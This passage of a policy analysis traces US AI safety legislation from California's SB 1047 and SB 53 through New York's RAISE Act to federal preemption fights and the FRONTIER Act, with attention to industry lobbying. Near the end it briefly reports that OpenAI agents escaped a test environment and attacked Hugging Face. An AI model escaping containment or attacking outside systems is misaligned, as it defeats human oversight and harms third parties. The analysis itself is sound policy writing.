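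The 56 percent figure combines two subjects, though, and only data centres were present in people's towns. Someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, jobs or a fear of superintelligence, and a vote against it doesn't show which. The AI researcher David Krueger argued in a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page that voters want a pause on AI itself. The ballots are consistent with his view but can't establish it. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won comfortably, did warn of extinction in his victory speech, saying that "tech titans build bunkers". But he too was attacking the companies' owners, which is an easier message than arguing for audits of safety plans.

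Campaign spending has also won less loyalty than either side might have hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. By the end, Leading the Future had just over $20 million left and planned to spend again in 2028.

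The industry may not need many allies in Congress, since blocking a federal bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that a president can still veto it.

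## Did the industry object to the bill's terms or to any binding rule?

Heavy spending on elections makes most sense if AI companies will fight any binding rule. If they only disliked certain clauses of SB 1047, advocates could have won them over more cheaply with a better draft. A company that objected to the terms should have softened when Wiener changed them, and should have accepted SB 53, which had no liability for harm, no audits and no shutdown requirement. One that objected to any binding rule should have kept opposing the bill after every concession, raising new objections as the old ones were addressed.

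Companies may also have objected to any binding rule but fought each one only as hard as they expected it to hurt them. Such a company would still oppose a weak bill but put much less effort into fighting it, so its position and its effort need separate attention.

### The August 2024 amendments

Technology companies and investors strongly opposed SB 1047 before it was amended. According to The Markup (2024), Meta told legislators that the bill would deter AI innovation in California, and Google said the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned of the death of the state's technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership.

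Some formal positions were milder than the letters. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites an Assembly analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns", and IBM as opposed outright. The article also reports that seven major companies, including Anthropic, were lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were. Companies do not always agree with their trade groups, though.

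Anthropic was the main proponent of the view that the bill's terms caused the opposition. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) attributed much of the opposition to provisions outside the bill's "safety core", by which it meant a published safety plan, honesty about the plan, and an incentive to make it work. The company asked Wiener to remove the new state regulator, the checks that cloud providers would have to make on customers, and most of the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. It hoped a narrower bill would attract wider support.

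In mid-August Wiener accepted many of these requests. Fortune (2024) reported that he replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and removed the proposed regulator. He also narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurs.

On 21 August two companies responded to the same amended text. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the benefits probably exceeded the costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological weapons and similar threats are matters of national security. It would leave subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

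Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing the safety plans but did not dispute what the plans had to contain. Redrafting the bill could not have met that objection, because any California law on frontier models is a state law.

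Business groups also maintained their opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition of business groups joined, said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill, but it also objected to specific terms, including liability, the customer checks and the shutdown requirement. It compared the liability provisions to holding an engine designer responsible for every dangerous car that someone later builds around the engine.

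Anthropic had taken the opposite view in July. It agreed that a court should not hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's plans, because the maker cannot prevent them. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, Anthropic argued, so a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe should share the liability. Anthropic, the company that did most to reshape SB 1047, therefore wanted to keep the feature that Wiener later blamed for the bill's defeat. It mainly objected to officials prescribing safety measures before the field had worked out which were best.

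Politicians did not soften much either. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the bill's author for adding flexibility and clarity, but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The bill kept gaining opponents after the amendments, including Nancy Pelosi, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill when it reached Newsom.

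On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summed up his side's frustration with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise."

The concessions also lost the bill some goodwill. In *California SB 1047*, written for the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) complained that lobbyists had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They objected most to the loss of the attorney general's power to sue before a model caused harm. They overstated that loss, because the final bill still let the attorney general seek court orders in advance, a power that Anthropic thought too broad. Still, Wiener had gained only one company's hedged letter in exchange for the concessions.

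This episode is weaker evidence of blanket opposition than Alexander suggested. Wiener changed the bill about two weeks before the Assembly voted, after most opponents had taken public positions. He also made only some of the changes Anthropic had proposed, so we don't know how companies would have responded to the full set. Anthropic told Newsom that some provisions were burdensome but did little to prevent catastrophes, and that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

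Dean Ball's reaction shows how hard it is to separate the two motives, even in one person. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he called Anthropic's July letter sensible and said he had hoped for a workable compromise. He listed the remaining flaws he saw, including a new Board of Frontier Models whose guidelines could become rules. But he admitted that part of his reaction might come from facing "any compromise" on a bill he had always considered fundamentally flawed.

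### How the opposition changed for SB 53

SB 53 is better evidence on this question, because Wiener removed most of the disputed provisions before he announced the full text. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered against SB 1047, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine opponents of SB 53 in September 2025. Four of the nine would have dropped their opposition in return for amendments, and none of the nine was an AI developer or a venture capital firm.

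The comparison makes SB 53 look slightly better than it should, because a trade group speaks for many companies and the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. But legislators' votes also shifted in SB 53's favor. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, with fewer than half as many votes against it as SB 1047 had drawn, though the Senate's vote of 29 to 8 was almost unchanged.

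The table follows the main companies and the state's chief business lobby through both bills.

| Organisation | SB 1047 before the amendments | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended | Good on balance, with doubts | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's office | Opposed it in a public letter | Lobbied against it |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Lobbied against it, with no public position |
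| Meta | "Concerns" | Opposed | Lobbied against it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against it | Campaigned against it | Not on the register; a partner, Martin Casado, praised the bill |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed as beyond repair | Opposed unless amended |

Three of the four AI developers in the table took the same side both times. OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta said they preferred federal regulation, according to Tech Brew's *What California’s landmark AI law means for US tech regulation*. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who found this disingenuous because OpenAI had never laid out coherent principles for federal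 regulation. He suspected the company simply wanted fewer bills.

But the companies fought much less visibly. They mostly complained in Wiener's office instead of in opinion articles, and their objections had shifted from warnings about the end of innovation to concerns about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that some companies were "just never going to be happy".

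Letters from business groups give some support to both explanations. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce insisted that no redrafting could save SB 1047. A year later, it joined two technology trade groups in thanking Wiener for improvements to SB 53 and asking for a 60-day period to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and lower penalties for paperwork errors. These requests suggest that the Chamber expected to have to comply with the law.

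On the other hand, the Chamber's coalition had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would reach far beyond large developers. In 2025 the trade groups' first complaint about SB 53 was that its main duties applied only to large developers, so risky models from small companies would not be covered. They called this consistent with their earlier position, and they had indeed criticised SB 1047's computing threshold as both too broad and too narrow. Still, a legislator who had exempted small companies in response to the 2024 warning could fairly feel that the groups had changed their objection.

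On this record, the milder terms did far more to reduce how hard the companies fought than to change their positions. That gives the first lesson partial support. Advocates who drop the most expensive duties can expect a less intense fight and perhaps one supportive developer, but not the industry's consent. This also helps explain why the fourth lesson appeals to people who want more than disclosure, since a bill with more expensive duties would probably bring back the more intense campaign.

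Two other changes make the effect of the terms look larger than it was. By the time of the SB 53 debate, most frontier companies except Meta had signed the EU code, which committed them to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. California's disclosure rules therefore added less work than they would have in 2024. Companies had also begun to put more effort into Washington and into elections, where a win could stop many state bills at once.

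### The late amendments to SB 53

Even this mild bill became weaker in its last weeks. The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 was strongest in July 2025. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers bills in private, weakened it on 29 August, and dozens more changes had been made by 5 September. The bill lost its audits and nine tenths of its maximum fine, and it also changed in several less noticed ways.

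- Companies no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone died or suffered injury as a result.
- The revenue at which the heavier duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and a state department now only makes recommendations to the legislature.
- Assessments of risks from models that a company uses internally went to the state in confidential summaries, and the public no longer saw them.

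The change to incident reporting matters because stolen model weights are dangerous even before anyone is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, required a report whenever such a theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

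One late change made the bill stricter. The bill had originally counted an incident as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 100 people, and legislators lowered the threshold to 50 after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, questioned the figure.

The committee's analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" but does not identify the opponents. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, the senator's staff said they could not answer, and nobody in the Capitol claimed credit.

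A few edits resemble requests that companies had made in public. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower rules, and the September 2025 changes removed them from SB 53. Anthropic may have influenced that change, but other employers had the same interest, and its letter about SB 1047 does not show that it made the same request about SB 53.

The three trade groups still opposed the bill after the concessions. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three days after the last major changes, but the company had been helping to draft the bill, so those changes may not have decided its position.

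### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic (2025) said it had endorsed SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he had seen a good idea at the heart of SB 1047 but feared exact testing rules would soon go out of date. This is consistent with the concern about rigid rules that the company expressed in both of its 2024 letters.

Anthropic had changed its mind on another point, or at least changed what it would accept. In August 2024 it told Newsom that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval. It thought the state should add stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance. SB 53 fines a company that breaks its own plan but provides no such incentive to make the plan good.

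In its endorsement, Anthropic asked that companies publish more detail about their tests and that regulators be able to update the rules, but it did not mention liability. The company may have decided that a weaker law was better than none, or become more comfortable with light rules as its business grew. The first explanation has more direct support in its public statements, where it stressed that minimum legal requirements would stop competitors from cutting back on safety work.

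### The complaint that critics reject every real bill

In August 2024, The Nation (2024) accused AI companies of wanting regulation, "but just not this regulation". Peter Salib, a legal scholar sceptical of most AI rules, later made a more careful version of the charge against thoughtful critics. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) asked why writers who accept that AI could kill thousands of people keep opposing the bills meant to prevent such deaths.

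Salib used the law professor Kevin Frazier's objections to the RAISE Act as an example. Frazier thought the penalties might be too small for large firms and too large for small ones, the attorney general would lack resources, some key terms were vague, and there might be too few auditors. Salib replied that most such complaints would apply to almost any law. Every statute uses some open-ended words, every regulator has a limited budget, and every fine hurts a small company more than a large one. A critic who rejects a bill on these grounds should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect a legislature to pass it.

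Salib named Ball as another offender, but Ball met this test within a few months by praising SB 53, which left out the oversight board, the liability for harm and the duty of reasonable care that he had attacked. So at least one leading critic of SB 1047 had meant his objections. The companies that opposed both bills did not show that they meant theirs, although their preference for a federal law could also be sincere.

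The RAISE Act should have drawn less opposition than SB 1047 and more than SB 53, because Alex Bores had dropped the shutdown requirement and the new oversight board but kept large fines and a duty to prevent unreasonable risks. Billy Richling, a spokesman for the act's Senate sponsor, told Tech Brew that the venture capital industry was spending heavily against it. He had an interest in saying so, but the investors behind the super PAC Leading the Future later made Bores their first target. Removing the clauses that had alarmed developers of open models did not end venture capital's opposition. But the remaining duties were still much heavier than SB 53's, so this case also fits the view that the industry fights bills in proportion to their cost.

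### What the share prices can show

Alexander's argument from AI stocks, which barely reacted to the veto, bears on the same question. Working through the numbers shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the bill would have reduced a company's value by a fraction D, and investors thought it had a probability p of becoming law. The share price before the veto should then have been lower by a fraction pD, and the veto should have raised it by pD / (1 − pD). Prediction markets put p at about one third the day before the veto, so if the bill would have cost a company 10 percent of its value, the veto should have raised its share price by about 3.4 percent.

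The jump has to stand out from the ordinary daily difference between a stock and the market. Alexander averaged four stocks, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft, so their random movements partly cancel out. If the four move independently, the average has half the daily variation of a single stock. The table shows, for three plausible sizes of that variation, how harmful the bill would have had to be for the jump to exceed two standard deviations, a common threshold for a result unlikely to be chance.

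| Typical daily gap between one stock and the market | Jump needed in the four-stock average | Damage the bill would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 × 0.5 = 1 percent | About 3 percent of value |
| 1.5 percent | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 percent | About 4.4 percent of value |
| 2 percent | 2 × 1 = 2 percent | About 5.9 percent of value |

These figures are somewhat low, because chip companies tend to rise and fall together, which leaves more noise in the average. The observed difference from the NASDAQ index was about zero. This is decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have devastated these four companies, but almost no evidence for or against damage of 1 or 2 percent.

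Alexander also pointed out that Uber's shares rose 35 percent after California voters freed it from rules on gig workers. He thought the defeat of a similarly harmful AI bill should have produced a similar jump. But if the bill had a one-third chance of becoming law, a 35 percent jump would mean that it would have destroyed about 78 percent of a company's value. A bill could do far less damage and still be very harmful.

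His choice of companies is another problem. Nvidia and TSMC make chips and would not have had to write safety plans for other people's models. Meta, which releases open models and had the most to fear from liability for what others do with them, was not among the four. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. If the bill had put a start-up out of business, the share prices would have reflected that only through its lost purchases of chips.

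A small loss is enough to explain a large lobbying campaign. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 0.1% loss is $2 billion, which would pay for a great many lobbyists but would be too small to detect in a day's trading. The flat share prices are therefore what we would expect whether the companies objected to the bill's actual costs or objected on principle.

### Whether SB 1047 made enemies

Even if the amendments had won little support and the terms had mattered less than Wiener believed, the fight could have done lasting damage by turning people against AI regulation. Anthropic had warned Newsom in writing that one of the worst things that could happen to the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules.

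Nate Soares thought the bill may have hardened some politicians against doing much. He named Newsom and Pelosi, as well as Ted Cruz and JD Vance.

The record supports him least on Newsom, who commissioned an expert report on the day of the veto and signed SB 53 a year later. Pelosi publicly opposed the bill and later endorsed Wiener's rival for her seat, but she had other reasons to side with San Francisco's technology industry. Vance told an international summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But Republicans had a larger target in President Biden's executive order on AI, which applied nationally and which Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. Cruz and Vance might well have taken the same position without SB 1047.

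Venture investors are a stronger case. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against the bill, and its founders then helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. The bill probably helped convince them that state legislators were a threat worth organising against. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tech Brew that legislators had learned from the fight which requirements companies resist and what coalitions they build. The companies presumably learned as much about their opponents. But the crypto industry had already shown that election spending could work well, and AI firms had far more money at stake each year, so a similar super PAC would probably have appeared anyway.

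Relations between OpenAI and Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also became hostile. In October 2025 Encode's Nathan Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that summer with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private communications, including some about SB 53. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. Because the dispute arose from that litigation, it is weak evidence that SB 1047 embittered OpenAI, but the request about SB 53 suggests that the company was also interested in Encode's legislative work.

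Without SB 1047, advocates would have avoided some of this hostility, but they would not have gained several things that came out of the fight. Newsom followed his veto by convening an expert group, and Wiener built SB 53 on its report. The fight also gave Bores a list of objections to answer when he drafted the RAISE Act.

A modest disclosure bill in 2024 might have avoided the worst of the dispute, and Anthropic would probably have supported it. It is less clear that other companies would have tolerated it. By 2025, SB 53's disclosure rules looked mild to them compared with SB 1047, which would have held them liable for disasters. If Wiener had started with disclosure in 2024, they would have compared it with having no law at all.

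## State laws first or federal law first?

In August 2024, OpenAI argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, and eight of California's House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, wrote to Newsom with a similar message. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued partly that developers of open models cannot control what users do with them. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also wrote with Eshoo to the Assembly's Speaker about federal work already under way, including a 2020 law they had helped to write. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the Biden administration were both making progress on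 it.

Nancy Pelosi is often grouped with them, but she did not object to state action as such. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). On KQED she said California, as the birthplace of AI, had a responsibility to do the right thing, but that this bill did not do the job.

Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in June 2024 that Congress should preempt state AI safety laws. But after the veto, Ball said a state could pass a transparency law if Congress did not.

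The bill's supporters answered that Congress would not act. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice to Pelosi and the eight signers, and found it surprising that members of Congress "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" would obstruct a state. Wiener did not claim that a state law was ideal, and his bill provided that it would give way to any federal law that preempted it, which it would have had to do anyway. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, later ran for Congress partly because he thought it was neglecting AI. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said that such rules would be better made in Washington, but that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them.

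After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and the other members, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Its leader, Brad Carson, who later led the Public First network, asked them to pass national versions of the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported similar calls from others. Five weeks after the veto, Donald Trump won the presidential election, and in January 2025 he rescinded Biden's order on AI. Lofgren may have been right to prefer a federal law, but she had forecast that one was coming, and by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

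### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, House Republicans put a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who works on catastrophic risk, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the clause would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

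The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, so fewer than 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Blackburn wanted national rules. Her office's draft, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would put a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, the kind of duty Wiener had just dropped from his California bill.

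The moratorium threatened laws on deepfakes, children's safety and catastrophes, so safety advocates had many allies against it. Its defeat is therefore weaker evidence of how a proposal targeting only frontier AI laws would fare. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, wrote nine days after the vote that state legislators believed they had a window to set rules for everyone else. They thought that if the states converged on similar principles, their laws could become the basis of a national standard, while very different laws would create the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters feared.

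After Congress refused to override state AI laws, the White House tried to do so by executive action. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of their federal broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued at each step that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

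No court had settled that by late November 2026, but the administration could pressure states without a ruling. While the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI act, the state replaced it with a lighter one. The original act was already controversial before the lawsuits, so they may only have hastened the change.

Utah is a clearer case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill similar to SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, heavier duties for companies earning at least $500 million, and 15 days to report an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. So advocates met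 federal opposition even after they had reduced their demands to disclosure, and even in a state that Republicans control. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. That doesn't show that voters backed his bill, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning.

### The bargain in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that she was persuaded by Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. On 4 June they published a draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption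 of state laws* (2026). In return, the federal government would have required safety plans, incident reports and outside audits.

Bullock thought this was the best federal framework anyone had introduced but still opposed it as written. His argument for federal rules is mainly about capacity. Illinois requires audits by law, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete to cause companies the least trouble. Similarly, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan, and the state cannot demand a better one. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for plans. Bullock admits that this depends on a Commerce Department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety.

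Bullock opposed the draft because it would have overridden too much state law. It covered laws "specifically regulating" development, and courts might consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cited a case about pigs in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated animals. The ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law may do. By the same reasoning, a state rule protecting children from chatbots could be struck down if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the clause in court. Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He expected growing risks to let states pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that had been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the freeze would have blocked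 them.

He also predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it overrode only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, and replaced them with strong federal versions.

Obernolte and Trahan moved most of the way there in July. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only those three areas. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, as well as rules on the use of AI systems and the protection of minors. The federal duties also became stronger. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Licensed organisations would also assess whether the very largest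 companies' precautions are adequate, whereas SB 53 only requires companies to follow their own plans.

The bill also lets the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final one would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring ten years in prison. These penalties are harsher than SB 1047's perjury clause, which investors warned in 2024 might jail founders, and the bill's lead sponsor is a Republican.

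One clause in that section makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The sponsors probably had in mind the events of 12 June, when the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime improvised without due process. His article on the June draft lists no emergency power equivalent to these orders.

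| Federal proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | 10 years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | The same, with emergency orders |
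| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text unpublished | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build new AI |

The July bill would probably stop California from enforcing the main disclosure duties in SB 53, although the word "new" leaves room for argument. The three areas it closes to states do not include liability for harm or a ban on releasing dangerous models. On its face, the bill would block most of the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener kept but still let a state pass the parts he gave up. Companies would surely ask a court to read the three areas more broadly.

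State laws shaped these federal texts in two ways. The drafters copied some of the June draft's transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, as Bullock points out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes the modest state laws as a possible blueprint for a national one. The state laws also gave Democrats something to trade. Obernolte wanted to preempt state laws but lost in 2025 because he had nothing to offer, and in 2026 he offered audits. If no state had passed a frontier law, he would have had less reason to offer anything. This is the best evidence for the view that state laws create pressure for a federal one, although Trahan credited Mythos, and both causes could have been necessary.

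### The federal position in December 2026

OpenAI had favoured federal rules in 2024, and Reuters reported that it called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies can abandon it more easily than a plan published under SB 53.

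Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. The July text instead set a ceiling that states could not exceed in the three areas.

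A floor removes most of what the industry wanted from a federal law. Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national standard so that companies need not follow dozens. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. With a floor, someone, probably a judge, would also have to decide whether a state law with stricter reporting but weaker audits is "more protective" than the federal one.

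The bill had not left committee, and bills that have not become law lapse when the old Congress ends in early January. Even the new Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on a panel in Washington on 1 December. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one either. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that a bill would be comprehensive.

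### Whether SB 1047 came too early

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in 2024, so a claim that it came too early is a claim about Governor Newsom. He vetoed it five weeks before a presidential election, after leading members of his party had asked him to. His veto message doesn't mention the election, and there is no public evidence that it influenced him. Timing mattered more clearly because federal policy changed. In September 2024 he could assume that a friendly administration was already working on the problem. When SB 53 reached him a year later, Trump had cancelled Biden's AI executive order, and the Senate had voted three months earlier to leave states free to regulate AI. Newsom had written in 2024 that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress didn't act, and Congress still hadn't acted.

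Newsom signed SB 53 months before Mythos and the AI incidents of 2026, so better evidence of harm does not explain his decision. Wiener's concessions on the bill's terms and the expert report explain more. Evidence probably did matter for heavier duties such as audits. In 2024 Lofgren asked for rules "based on empirical data", and nobody then could point to a frontier model that had caused a serious incident. Legislators removed audits from SB 53 in 2025, but by July 2026 members of both parties in the House were sponsoring a bill with audits and a power to suspend models.

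The incidents played a smaller part in that than the timing suggests. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same week news broke that OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, who argued for the bill by citing an escape that week as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft seven weeks before, and Trahan was responding to a company's announcement of what its model could do.

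Their effect may be clearer in what followed. In November a bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The White House had seen the same events but chose a voluntary accord.

Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter to Newsom, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act and warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". He was the only one of the letter's eight signers among the bill's six original sponsors, though two of the others, Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, had since left Congress. Peters can say that he always wanted a federal law, and the bill supports that claim. But he and his colleagues took two years to introduce one, and by then California had enacted SB 53.

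Advocates have changed what they want from Washington. Bullock treats the state laws as a foundation and does not call SB 1047 premature, and he now argues that waiting for Congress to produce something perfect is indefensible, because the executive branch will improvise in the meantime. Fiefia told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. OpenAI had proposed nearly the same division when it opposed SB 1047. But Fiefia also plans to bring his frontier bill back to the Utah legislature in 2027.

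## Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

The advocates who dropped liability to get SB 53 signed considered their work unfinished. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Tech Brew that the law was "really a first step". The Center for AI Safety welcomed it but still wanted external audits and a ban on certain risky deployments.

Woodside expected disclosure to give policymakers better evidence of which risks are most likely, and expected them to revise the law as they learned more. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations under SB 53 give them a regular occasion to do so. A first law may also make later ones easier to adopt. A company that already employs people to write safety plans and file reports will find the next requirement cheaper than the first, and legislators who saw no damage to the industry after voting for one AI law have less to fear from a second.

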